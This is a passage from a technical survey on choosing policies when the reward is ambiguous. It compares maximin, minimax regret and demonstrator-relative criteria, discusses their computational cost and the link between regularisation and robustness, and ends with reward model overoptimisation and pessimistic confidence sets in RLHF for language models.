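| Minimax normalised regret | c 6/7, a 1/7 | c 6/7, a 1/7 | c 6/7, a 1/7 |

Normalised regret is the only criterion in the table that depends solely on each candidate's policy order. However, it assumes that the difference between the worst and best policies matters equally under every candidate. Even if the true stakes under R2 were a hundredth of those under R1, the agent would hedge against R2 just as much. When the candidates share a real unit, such as money, normalising discards the information in their scale.

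The result also depends on the worst policy available, even if nobody would consider using it. Suppose the agent gains a fourth action that earns 0 under R1 and −54 under R2. This action is never better than b, and adding it does not change ordinary minimax regret. But it widens the gap between the best and worst policies under R2 from 6 to 60, which makes the normalised regret of every other mistake under R2 ten times smaller. The policy that minimises the largest normalised regret then takes a with probability 14/17 instead of 1/7, and its ordinary regret under R2 rises from 2.57 to 5.29.

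### Measuring from a demonstrator

If someone has demonstrated the task, the demonstrator's J can serve as another zero point. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, choose the policy that maximises the smallest value of J_R(π) − J_R(π_E) over the candidate rewards R, where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. They describe this as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and the environment then chooses the reward that minimises this difference. The value of the game, v\*, is the margin over the demonstrator that the learner can guarantee.

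This margin is never negative, because the learner could always copy the demonstrator and get a margin of 0. So if the true reward is among the candidates, the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator.

The learner may do better than the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator takes each of the three actions a third of the time, for a J of 5 under R1 and 3.33 under R2. Taking c with probability 25/27 and a otherwise gives 5.37 and 3.70, so the learner gains 0.37 whichever reward is true. If the demonstrator always takes b, however, the learner can only copy it, because every other policy has a lower J under R2. The guarantee still holds, but the learner has a regret of 10 if R1 is true. Adding a constant to a reward never affects this criterion, because the constant cancels in the difference between the two policies' J, but rescaling a reward can change which policy is chosen.

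Syed and Schapire's candidates are weighted averages of features, measurable properties of a state such as a car's speed. The weights are unknown but can't be negative, so the designer has to know whether more of each feature is good or bad. The learner's improvement on the demonstrator comes entirely from this knowledge. If the designer isn't sure about a feature, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, any change from the demonstrator's behavior that raises the return under one candidate lowers it equally under another, so v\* is zero and the learner imitates the demonstrator.

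In practice, the learner has to estimate the demonstrator's behaviour from a limited number of trajectories. Syed and Schapire prove that, with high probability, the true J of the learned policy is at least the demonstrator's J plus v\*, minus a small error. The number of trajectories required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but with the square of 1/(1 − γ), so it is much larger for tasks where the distant future matters.

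Syed and Schapire tested their method in a simple driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and didn't care about collisions, hitting 1.1 cars per second. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which matches the demonstrator's features, also hit 1.1 per second, while Syed and Schapire's learner drove just as fast but hit 0.5. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. From this demonstrator, the learner produced a policy that drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

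Without a demonstrator, the method becomes ordinary maximin over the features. The learned policy again drove at medium speed without collisions, which Syed and Schapire describe as driving as fast as possible without risking a collision. This sensible result depends on the constants in the features. The speed feature ranged from 1/2 to 1, while the two safety features were 1/2 at best, so speed was never the worst case and the learner gained nothing by trading safety for it. If the designer had subtracted 1/2 from the speed feature, the preference for speed would have been the same, but speed would have been the worst case at medium speed, and the maximin policy would have driven faster and had some collisions.

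### Arguments for and against each criterion

Critics of maximin usually call it too cautious. Suppose the reward for running the machine fast lies between 4 and 9, and the operator knows the other rewards. Occupancies can't be negative, so a policy's J is lowest when the reward is 4. At that reward, "fast, then repair" has a J of 5.6 and the slow policy has 6, so maximin selects the slow policy. But if the reward is 9, running fast has a J of 13.6, and the operator has given up 7.6 to avoid a possible loss of 0.4. Under minimax regret, the operator chooses randomly once at the start, running the machine fast (with repairs) with probability 0.95 and slowly otherwise. The regret is then at most 0.38.

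In general, when each entry of the reward function has its own bounds, maximin optimises the reward function with every entry at its lower bound, so the upper bounds make no difference. Rigter and colleagues note that assuming independent bounds makes over-caution worse, because it lets everything go wrong at once.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a case where the size of the majority favoring a change has no effect on maximin's choice. A planner knows how much welfare people get from the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1, but for a new policy knows only who would prefer it. Suppose everyone gets 0.6 now and 90% prefer the change. Those 90% might gain almost nothing, and the other 10% might fall to 0, so average welfare could be as low as 0.54. Maximin therefore keeps the status quo, and would do so as long as even one person opposed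 the change.

Average welfare under the new policy could also be as high as 0.96. The largest possible regret is therefore 0.36 if the planner keeps the status quo and 0.06 if the planner changes it, so a planner who minimises the largest regret adopts the new policy. The paper shows that, in general, this planner adopts the new policy when the share of people who prefer it exceeds the current average welfare.

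Regan and Boutilier make a similar case for minimax regret, a criterion that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested but didn't endorse. Its guarantee is easy for a designer to interpret. In the three-action example, no policy can beat the selected one by more than 3.33, whichever candidate reward is true. Regan and Boutilier compared the two criteria on 20 random decision problems with 10 states and 5 actions, asking questions to narrow the bounds on the rewards. The minimax-regret policies had much lower regret under the true reward, although part of this advantage may come from the questions, since the choice of questions depended partly on the criterion.

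A guarantee about regret is little help to someone who needs a minimum return. If the user of the three-action policy needs a J of at least 4, maximin achieves it under both candidate rewards, while the minimax-regret policy falls to 2.67 under R2. Maximin is easiest to defend when the return has a meaningful zero, as with money or survival rates. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) uses maximin to choose rules for treating patients when the data only partly determine the effects. The paper rejects using a prior because that would bring back the kind of unsupported assumption the bounds were meant to avoid.

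The same paper objects that minimax regret makes the evaluation of each option depend on all the others. For example, suppose the agent has a different fourth action, d, which earns −20 under R1 and 12 under R2. This raises the best attainable J under R2 from 6 to 12, which adds 6 to the regret of every other action under R2. The minimax-regret policy changes from taking a and c to taking b with probability 3/7 and c with probability 4/7. It never takes d, but adding d removes a from the policy. The maximin policy doesn't change, because maximin doesn't compare policies with the best alternative. Defenders of regret can reply that d is relevant because it shows how much the agent could lose under R2, but a designer might find it odd that the choice between a and b depends on an option the agent won't use.

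Criteria based on a distribution avoid the extremes if the distribution is good. A prior can give a remote possibility less weight than a likely one, which no worst-case criterion can do. But when several rewards fit unlimited data equally well, their relative weights depend only on the prior, and more data of the same kind can't correct them. Lazzati and Metelli choose a worst-case criterion because they know that the true reward is in the feasible set but have no distribution over that set.

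Their framework minimises the largest loss, which is the largest regret when the task is to find a good policy. They use this minimum to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. In the three-action example, every policy has a regret of at least 3.33 under one of the two rewards, so choosing a different policy won't help a designer who can't accept a loss of that size.

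## How are worst-case policies computed, and at what cost?

When the reward is known, finding the best policy is a linear program over the polytope of attainable occupancies. With a finite list of candidate rewards, the maximin and minimax regret policies can also be found by linear programming. If the candidate rewards fill a polytope, the maximin policy is still easy to compute, but the minimax regret policy becomes hard to compute.

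### A finite list of rewards

Suppose the candidates are R₁, …, Rₘ. For maximin, we add one unknown number v to the occupancies η(s, a) and solve

maximise v subject to v ≤ Σ η(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) for every i,

along with the bookkeeping equations and η ≥ 0. The constraints keep v at or below the policy's J under each candidate, so the highest possible v is the best worst case.

For minimax regret, we first solve an ordinary decision problem for each candidate to find its best attainable expected return, Jᵢ\*. These are now constants, so the rest is linear too:

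minimise δ subject to Jᵢ\* − Σ η(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) ≤ δ for every i.

With 500 states, 4 actions and 20 candidates, the program has 2,001 unknowns, 500 equations and 20 inequalities, plus the constraint η ≥ 0. A program of this size is small for a modern solver.

For example, suppose the machine's operator knows only that a repair costs either 2 or 6. The best attainable J is 7.2 if it costs 2 and 6 if it costs 6. The solver returns an occupancy of 1.2 for running fast, 0.5 for running slowly and 0.3 for repairing, so the operator should run the machine fast with probability 1.2/1.7, or about 0.71, whenever it is working. This policy has a regret of 0.3 at both costs. Solvers also return a multiplier for each inequality, and these multipliers are the weights of the least favourable prior, here 1/4 on the cost of 2 and 3/4 on the cost of 6. Under this prior, the average repair cost is 5, at which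 running fast and running slowly are equally good, and every policy has an average regret of at least 0.3.

The linear program relies on random policies. Suppose a process starts in one of n states with equal probability and ends after one action. State i has a whole number aᵢ. Action A earns aᵢ under R₁ and nothing under R₂, and action B does the reverse. A deterministic policy splits the numbers into two groups, and its worst case is best when the two sums are as close as possible. Finding the best deterministic policy therefore also settles whether the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Choosing between A and B with equal probability in every state makes the expected returns under R₁ and R₂ equal without any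 search.

### Maximin over a polytope

A polytope Cr ≤ d contains infinitely many rewards. A policy's expected return J is linear in the reward, so its lowest value occurs at a corner of the polytope, but there may be too many corners to list. With 10 states, 5 actions, and separate upper and lower bounds on the reward for each state-action pair, there are 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵.

Linear programming duality avoids the list. Suppose the operator knows that a fast step earns f ≥ 4, that a repair earns r ≥ −6, and that f + r ≥ 1. The J of "fast, then repair" is 1.6f + 0.4r. If we multiply the first inequality by 1.2 and the last by 0.4 and add them up, we get

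1.6f + 0.4r = 1.2f + 0.4(f + r) ≥ 1.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2.

The multipliers prove that J is at least 5.2 without any search through the rewards. No better bound is possible, because J is exactly 5.2 when f = 4 and r = −3. Duality guarantees that some choice of multipliers always gives the exact minimum. A solver can therefore look for the multipliers z and the occupancies η at the same time:

maximise −d·z subject to Cᵀz = −η, z ≥ 0 and the bookkeeping equations.

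A worst-case policy can be computed with a single linear program, which has one additional unknown for each inequality that describes the set of possible rewards. Regan and Boutilier used a different method in their experiments on eliciting rewards. It computes maximin policies by repeatedly solving pairs of linear programs, and they found it much faster than their method for minimax regret.

### Why the largest regret is harder

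A policy's largest regret is the highest value of r·g − r·η over all rewards r in the set and all rival policies, where g is the rival's occupancies. The term r·g multiplies two unknowns, so this maximization isn't a linear program. It is easy to find the best r for a fixed rival or the best rival for a fixed r, but hard to find both together.

Alternating between finding the best rival policy and finding the reward that most favours it can fail even in a tiny problem. Suppose the reward for running fast lies between 4 and 9, and the operator tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between "fast, then repair" and "slow". The regret of this coin-toss policy is 0.2 if the reward is 4, falls to zero at 4.25, and rises to 3.8 at 9. A search that starts at 4 finds that the best rival is "slow". The reward at which "slow" has the largest advantage is again 4, so the search stops at a regret of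 0.2 and misses the maximum of 3.8.

Xu and Mannor (2009) proved in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. The partition problem gives an idea of why. In the process with n states, let action A now earn xᵢ in state i and action B earn −xᵢ. The designer knows only that each xᵢ is between −1 and 1 and that a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ = 0. The coin-tossing policy has a J of 0 under every reward, while the best policy's J is the average size of the xᵢ. Its largest regret is therefore 1 if every xᵢ can be 1 or −1, which is possible only if the numbers aᵢ split into two groups with equal sums. For example, 1, 2 and 3 split this way because 1 + 2 = 3, but 1, 1 and 3 don't, so the largest regret for them is 8/9.

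The coin-tossing policy also minimises the largest regret here. Swapping A and B throughout any policy leaves its largest regret unchanged, because the set contains the negative of each of its rewards. The even mixture of the policy and its swapped version tosses a fair coin in every state, and its largest regret can't exceed that of the original policy. So an algorithm that computed the minimax regret quickly would also solve the partition problem quickly, even though only a few inequalities describe this set of rewards.

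### Generating constraints one at a time

Regan and Boutilier start from the linear program for a finite list of reward functions. Covering the whole reward polytope would take one constraint for every corner, but only a few of these constraints affect the answer. Their method, first published in 2009, adds constraints as needed.

1. The master problem finds the policy with the smallest largest regret, counting only the pairs of a reward and a rival found so far. This is a linear program.
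2. The subproblem finds the reward and rival that give this policy the largest regret over the whole set.
3. If this regret equals the master problem's value, the policy is optimal and the method stops. Otherwise, it adds the new pair to the master problem and repeats.

The method takes three rounds to find the previous section's minimax-regret policy for the machine with a reward of 4 to 9 for running fast. The master problem's value starts at zero because regret is never negative.

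| Round | Policy from the master problem | Master problem's value | Worst reward for running fast | True largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow (an arbitrary start) | 0 | 9 | 7.6 |
| 2 | fast, then repair | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | fast with probability 0.95, otherwise slow | 0.38 | 4 or 9 | 0.38 |

The master problem's value never exceeds the minimax regret, because the master problem leaves out some of the adversary's options. The subproblem's value is the current policy's largest regret, so it is never below the minimax regret. If the operator stops after the second round, for example, the policy's largest regret is at most 0.4 more than the minimax regret.

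All the difficulty is in the subproblem. To remove the product of two unknowns, Regan and Boutilier describe the rival by its expected return V(s) from each state instead of its occupancies. A variable I(s, a) is 1 if the rival takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. The program maximises the rival's J, which is the average of V over the starting states, minus r·η, subject to

V(s) ≤ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') + M(1 − I(s, a)),

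with one action per state and r in the ambiguity set. M is a number large enough to make the inequality irrelevant for actions the rival doesn't take. For the action it does take, the last term is zero, so V(s) can't be more than that action earns. Every term is now linear, but the variables I must be whole numbers. Such a mixed-integer program may force the solver to try a huge number of combinations.

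In Regan and Boutilier's tests on random problems with 10 states, the gap between the two bounds shrank quickly in the early rounds. The time needed for an exact answer grew faster than the number of states, and they considered exact computation feasible only for small problems.

A faster version allows I(s, a) to be a fraction. The subproblem becomes a linear program, but V can then include part of M, which overstates the rival's return. The reward it finds still belongs to the ambiguity set, so the method solves an ordinary decision problem for that reward to get the rival's correct return. Over 100 random problems, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. A problem about allocating computing resources, with 90 states and 10 actions, took under 3 seconds per solution.

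The faster version may miss the worst reward, so it can underestimate the largest regret and stop too early. A small average error doesn't give the designer a guarantee for a particular policy. The uncorrected solution to the relaxed subproblem gives an upper bound, but that bound can be much too high because of the leak.

### Policies that are optimal for some candidate

The rival in the largest-regret calculation is always optimal for some reward in the set, since otherwise the adversary could pick a better rival. Policies with this property are called non-dominated. If the designer has a list of all of them, they can replace the mixed-integer program with a small linear program for each rival g, which finds the reward r that maximizes r·g − r·η. For example, when only the reward for running fast is uncertain, the list contains just "fast, then repair" and "slow".

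Xu and Mannor combine all these small programs into one large linear program. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, solve them separately in the subproblem of their constraint method. They compared the approaches on very small random problems with 3 to 7 states and 5 actions. The large program took more than 100 seconds once there were over 1,000 non-dominated policies. The separate programs took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version. These times don't include finding the non-dominated policies, which can take far longer than using them.

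The πWitness algorithm starts the list with the best policy for an arbitrary reward. It then considers deviating from a listed policy for one action before following it as usual. A linear program searches the set for a reward under which this deviation does better than every policy on the list. If there is one, the algorithm finds the best policy for that reward and adds it. The list is complete when no such deviation from any listed policy does better than every listed policy under any reward in the set. This test is sufficient because a policy that isn't optimal for a reward can always be improved by changing a single action.

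The total time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of the list of non-dominated policies. Minimax regret is therefore easy to compute for classes of problems with few such policies, despite the general hardness result. The length of the list depends mainly on how many separate numbers determine the reward. Regan and Boutilier varied this count from 2 to 8 in random problems with 64 states.

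| Numbers that determine the reward | Average number of non-dominated policies | Average time for πWitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

By contrast, with two such numbers, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average list only from about 3 policies to 11. So a large environment is manageable if a few features determine the reward, but even a small one may be unmanageable if every reward can vary separately.

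An incomplete list is often good enough. Suppose that, for every reward in the set, the best policy on the list has a J within ε of the best attainable J. Ignoring the missing policies then underestimates any policy's largest regret by at most ε, so a policy chosen with the incomplete list has a largest regret within ε of the minimum. (Regan and Boutilier state a looser bound of 2ε.) In problems with 256 states and six reward numbers, lists of 500 policies gave an average relative error below 2%. Building such a list took under two hours, but computing the minimax regret with it took less than 0.4 seconds. The designer can build the list once and reuse it as new information shrinks the set of rewards. However, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that complete lists are generally so long that they lose much of their advantage. They propose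 adding and removing policies as information arrives.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, find the list of non-dominated policies by dividing the reward set into regions. Each policy on the list is optimal in one region, and linear inequalities give the region's borders. For example, suppose the machine's reward f for running fast is between 4 and 9 and its reward r for a repair is between −6 and −2. The reward set is then a rectangle, and the line 4f + r = 15 divides it into a region where running fast is best and one where running slowly is best. The algorithm starts in any region, finds the optimal policy across each border, and continues until it has visited every region. The linear programs for crossing a border stay the same size as the list grows, so the total time is proportional to the number of non-dominated policies. πWitness compares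 each change to a policy with the entire list, so its linear programs grow with the list.

A faster, approximate version follows random straight lines across the map and records the regions they cross. Oh and Kim tested it on problems with 64 states, four reward numbers and an average of 10,697 non-dominated policies. It brought the error in minimax regret below 5% in 26 seconds, while πWitness took 243 seconds. However, because it picks lines at random rather than aiming for the most useful regions, it needed 730 policies to reach that level, compared with 72 for πWitness. It got the error below 1% in 33 seconds, which πWitness didn't manage within the 20-minute limit. The number of non-dominated policies can still grow exponentially with the number of states, which remains a difficulty for both methods.

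### Preparing several policies in advance

Sometimes the designer will learn which candidate is true just before the agent starts. The designer could prepare a policy for every candidate in advance, but each policy may need testing, approval and staff training. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose k policies so that, whichever candidate is true, the best of them has a small regret. In the three-action example, preparing "always a" and "always b" reduces the largest regret from 3.33 to zero.

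If there are finitely many candidate rewards and random policies are acceptable, we can divide the candidates into k groups and solve the linear program for each group. There are 511 ways to divide ten candidates into two groups, which is manageable, but 524,287 ways to divide twenty.

Lutz and colleagues consider only deterministic policies that depend on the current state, and their candidate environments can differ in transition probabilities as well as rewards. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1 by encoding another NP-hard problem, deciding whether the clauses of a logical formula can all be true at once. Each variable has a state where the agent's action sets it to true or false, and each clause has a candidate environment where the agent earns a reward once its choices make the clause true. A policy has zero regret in every environment exactly when its choices make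 every clause true. The environments in this proof differ in their transitions, so it doesn't show that the linear program for a finite list of rewards is hard to solve. But the partition example above shows that the problem with a finite list of rewards also becomes hard when random policies are ruled out.

The KAPS algorithm searches through groupings of the candidates and, within each group, through policies. At each point in the search, it has fixed or forbidden some actions. Under these restrictions, it computes the best J for each candidate separately. This estimate is optimistic because the whole group must share a single policy. If the estimate still gives a larger regret than the best solution so far, KAPS skips the branch.

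With one policy (k = 1) and a five-minute limit, KAPS proved its answer optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an earlier mixed-integer program. The test closest to an ambiguous reward is a maintenance problem in which only labour and material costs are uncertain. KAPS solved a version with 501 states and 18 candidates in 9 seconds. But finding the best policy for each candidate and keeping the one with the lowest maximum regret gave the same regret in about a second, so KAPS added only the proof that no deterministic policy does better. On every benchmark, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one, and on two benchmarks it eliminated regret.

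*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies sets of possibly randomized policies for problems where the reward is known but the transition probabilities can lie anywhere in a polytope. Comparing two fixed policies under ambiguous rewards is a linear program with its worst case at a corner of the set of possible rewards, but with uncertain transitions the worst case may be in the interior of the polytope. In one of the paper's examples, the difference between two policies is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), where x is an unknown transition probability, and this difference is largest at the irrational value x = 4 − 2√3. Deciding whether a given set of policies keeps regret below a threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers. This is true even when the uncertainty for each state-action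 pair is independent of the others.

Despite this, a simple procedure worked well in tests. It divides the uncertain parameters into 100 cells, finds a good policy for each cell, and groups policies with similar regrets. In a data-centre cooling problem, the largest regret observed was 14.28 with one policy, 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. Each figure comes from 1,000 random environments, so the true worst-case regret may be larger. The agent then finds the best of these policies by trying them and observing their returns. An agent with an ambiguous reward may be unable to do this, because it may never observe the true reward.

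### When the reward in each state varies independently

A set of rewards is rectangular if the reward in each state can vary independently of the others. For such a set, maximin is equivalent to ordinary optimisation with a penalty on the policy, as Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) showed in *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence between Robustness and Regularization*. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation.

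Let R̂ be the best estimate of the reward. In each state s, the true rewards for the available actions form a list that lies within Euclidean distance ε of the estimated list. The total occupancy of state s is w(s) = Σₐ η(s, a), and the policy takes action a there with probability π(a | s). If u(s, a) is the amount by which the estimate is too high, the true J is

J_R̂(π) − Σₛ w(s) Σₐ π(a | s) u(s, a).

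The adversary wants the sum to be as large as possible. No w(s) is negative and each state has its own limit ε, so the adversary can solve each state separately. The largest value of Σₐ π(a | s) u(s, a) occurs when u points in the same direction as the list of action probabilities, and it equals ε‖π(· | s)‖, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. The policy's lowest J is therefore

J_R̂(π) − ε Σₛ w(s) ‖π(· | s)‖.

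With ε = 1, a deterministic choice has length 1, so the penalty is 1 per visit. An even choice among four actions has length √(4 × 1/16) = 0.5, so the penalty falls to 0.5. Mixing actions reduces the penalty because the adversary must spread a limited total error over all of them instead of concentrating it on one.

How much randomness helps depends on the shape of the set.

| Limit on the errors in each state | Penalty per visit | One action | Even choice among four |
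|---|---|---|---|
| each error at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean length at most 1 | Euclidean length of π | 1 | 0.5 |
| sizes of errors add up to at most 1 | largest action probability | 1 | 0.25 |

If each error has its own limit, the adversary can make every action worse by the full amount, so mixing actions has no advantage.

A rectangular set also allows the designer to compute the policy by dynamic programming, one state at a time. The designer guesses the return from each state, chooses the action probabilities that maximise the penalised return, and repeats with the resulting values until they stop changing. For the machine with its original rewards and ε = 1, the deterministic policy "fast, then repair" has a worst-case J of 7.2 − 2 = 5.2. The best policy under the penalty always repairs a broken machine but runs a working one fast only 73% of the time. This raises the worst-case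 J to 5.30 but lowers J under the estimated reward from 7.2 to 6.92. With two actions, mixing is worthwhile only if their returns differ by less than ε. Here the difference is about 0.6 in the working state and 2.8 in the broken state.

### Entropy and KL penalties

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already use a penalty that favours random policies. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) shows that such penalties generally correspond to an adversary who changes the reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) describes the reward changes that a KL penalty protects against.

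The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy π departs from a reference policy π₀. In one state it is KL = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), and the algorithm subtracts KL/β from the reward, so a smaller β means a stronger penalty. Let u(a) again be the amount by which the estimated reward of action a is too high. For any errors u, the concavity of the logarithm gives

Σₐ π(a) u(a) ≤ KL/β + (1/β) ln Σₐ π₀(a) exp(βu(a)).

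If the errors u(a) satisfy Σₐ π₀(a) exp(βu(a)) ≤ 1, the loss they cause is at most the KL penalty. The loss equals the penalty when u(a) = (1/β) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), so the penalty is the worst-case loss over all errors that satisfy that inequality.

For instance, let two actions have estimated rewards of 1 and 0, with β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses between them evenly. The best policy with the penalty takes the better action 73% of the time. In the worst case, the adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, so both actions earn 0.62 and the agent gains nothing by changing its probabilities.

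An entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant. With four actions and β = 1, the penalty for a deterministic policy is ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than for a uniform one.

The inequality also shows how much protection remains when the errors don't meet the condition. Suppose β = 1 and the reward for an action is 13.8 too high. If the reference policy takes this action one time in a million, the last term is only about 0.69, so the KL penalty covers nearly all of the possible loss. If the reference policy takes it nine times in ten, the last term is about 13.7, and the guarantee is almost useless. A KL penalty therefore protects well against large errors on actions the reference policy rarely takes, but not on actions it takes often.

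The penalty also fails to protect against an error that makes every action in a state look better by the same amount. It is zero if the agent copies the reference policy in that state, so it doesn't discourage the agent from going there. In a process with several states, such an error can lead the agent to the wrong state. A Euclidean ball with a larger radius in the more doubtful states would discourage the agent from entering them. A later section covers KL penalties in the training of language models.

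### Why independent states make the adversary too strong

A designer may use a rectangular set for convenience even when the errors in different states are related. The worst-case guarantee is still valid if the set contains every possible reward, but it may be far too pessimistic. For example, suppose the designer knows only that the Euclidean length of the vector of errors is at most ε. The penalty is then ε times the Euclidean length of the vector of occupancies. With ε = 1, "fast, then repair" loses √(1.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.65, compared with 2 if the adversary can use the full ε in each state.

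The difference grows with the number of states. If a deterministic policy spends equal time in 100 states, the penalty under the rectangular set is ten times the penalty under the shared limit. Under the shared limit, the states can't be solved separately, but J minus the penalty is still concave in the occupancies, so standard convex solvers can maximise it.

The problem is worse for regret. Regan and Boutilier point out that splitting the calculation into stages would let the adversary choose a different reward at each stage. Suppose an agent acts twice in the same state, without discounting. Action x earns an unknown reward between 0 and 1, the same both times, and action y earns 1/2. An agent that takes x and then y has a regret of 1/2 whether x earns 0 or 1. An adversary who can change the reward between steps can set x's reward to 0 when the agent takes x and to 1 when the agent takes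 y. The regret then appears to be 1, although no fixed reward for x produces a regret above 1/2.

Maximin doesn't have this problem when each reward has its own bounds, because the worst case at every step is then the lower bound. Regret also depends on what the rival does. The adversary raises an action's reward if the rival takes it more often than the agent, and lowers it if the agent takes it more often. That comparison is between their total occupancies over the whole process, so the adversary must choose one reward for all the steps together.

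## Do these methods protect language models trained on learned rewards?

Developers often adjust language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer first trains a model to imitate good replies. People then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. In one of the survey's examples, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One reply is "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources. The person prefers the second reply, so fitting the reward model raises that reply's score relative to the first. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to give replies with a high learned reward.

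Many RLHF methods treat each prompt x as a separate one-step problem, like the three-action example, in which the action is a complete reply y. The expected return is then an average over prompts and replies:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the prompts and y from π(· | x).

The transition probabilities are known, so all the ambiguity is in r. The developer maximises J under the learned reward r̂, usually minus a penalty β · KL for departing from the reference policy π₀. A larger β means a stronger penalty, the reverse of the previous section's convention. The policy that maximises this penalised objective has π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β).

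### The rise and fall of the true score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as this optimisation proceeds. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, who could not have judged every version of the policy. The gold model supplied the preferences for training a proxy reward model and then scored the resulting policies. The proxy score kept rising as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point increased. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of that divergence, then peaked and fell.

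With d = √KL, their formula for the gold score is d(a − b ln d), where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its data. The score peaks where the derivative is zero, at ln d = a/b − 1. It returns to its starting value when d is e times its value at the peak, which makes the KL about 7.4 times as large. A policy whose score peaks at a KL of 10 would therefore lose all its improvement by a KL of about 74.

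A simple model explains the square root. If the learned and true rewards of the reference policy's replies follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, weighting the replies by exp(r̂/β) raises the learned reward by √(2 · KL) standard deviations and the true reward by r√(2 · KL). At a KL of 8 and r = 0.9, these gains are 4 and 3.6. Under this model the true reward would keep rising with KL, so the fall in the gold score means that the relationship between the two rewards changes as the policy moves into unfamiliar replies.

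Later work found the same rise and fall in the true score with direct alignment methods, which adjust the policy from comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted them well. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula. Correcting for reply length did not remove overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use their curves to work out how many comparisons would postpone the peak to a given KL.

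### Confidence sets and coverage

More comparisons help only if they concern the right replies. Suppose replies a and b both have a true reward of 0, and c has −1. Labellers compare a with b thousands of times but c with a only once. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, c wins 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted reward for c is as high as the model allows, and the optimiser always chooses c. The expected regret is 0.27, however many times labellers compare a with b.

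Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) that this kind of failure can persist as the data grow. In one problem with four actions, optimising the best-fitting reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons. As a remedy, they proposed applying maximin to a confidence set.

They assume that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ lists d known features of a prompt and reply. The fit gives an estimate θ̂ of the weights. The matrix Σ records which feature differences the labellers have seen: it is the average of (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀))(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀))ᵀ over the n comparisons. With high probability, the true weights satisfy

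(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f².

This ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and wide in the others. The small constant λ keeps the matrix invertible. If φ̄(π) denotes the average features of a policy's replies, the policy's lowest J over the ellipsoid is

θ̂ · (φ̄(π) − v) − f‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ̄(π) − v)‖.

The pessimistic policy maximises this quantity. The vector v is a reference point, such as the most common features in the data. It matters because comparisons can't determine a constant common to all replies. In Zhu and colleagues' example, two replies have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The labellers never see a difference in the first feature, so without v the penalty can grow without limit as λ shrinks. Subtracting (1, 0) from both replies sets the first feature to zero, which prevents this growth.

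To bound the regret, write J for the true expected return measured from v, and J_low for its lowest value over the ellipsoid. Let π\* be the truly best policy and π̂ the pessimistic one. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, then

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) − J_low(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) − J_low(π\*) ≤ 2f‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ̄(π\*) − v)‖.

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest J_low. With the value of f that Zhu and colleagues derive, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

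C · √((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ̄(π\*) − v)‖,

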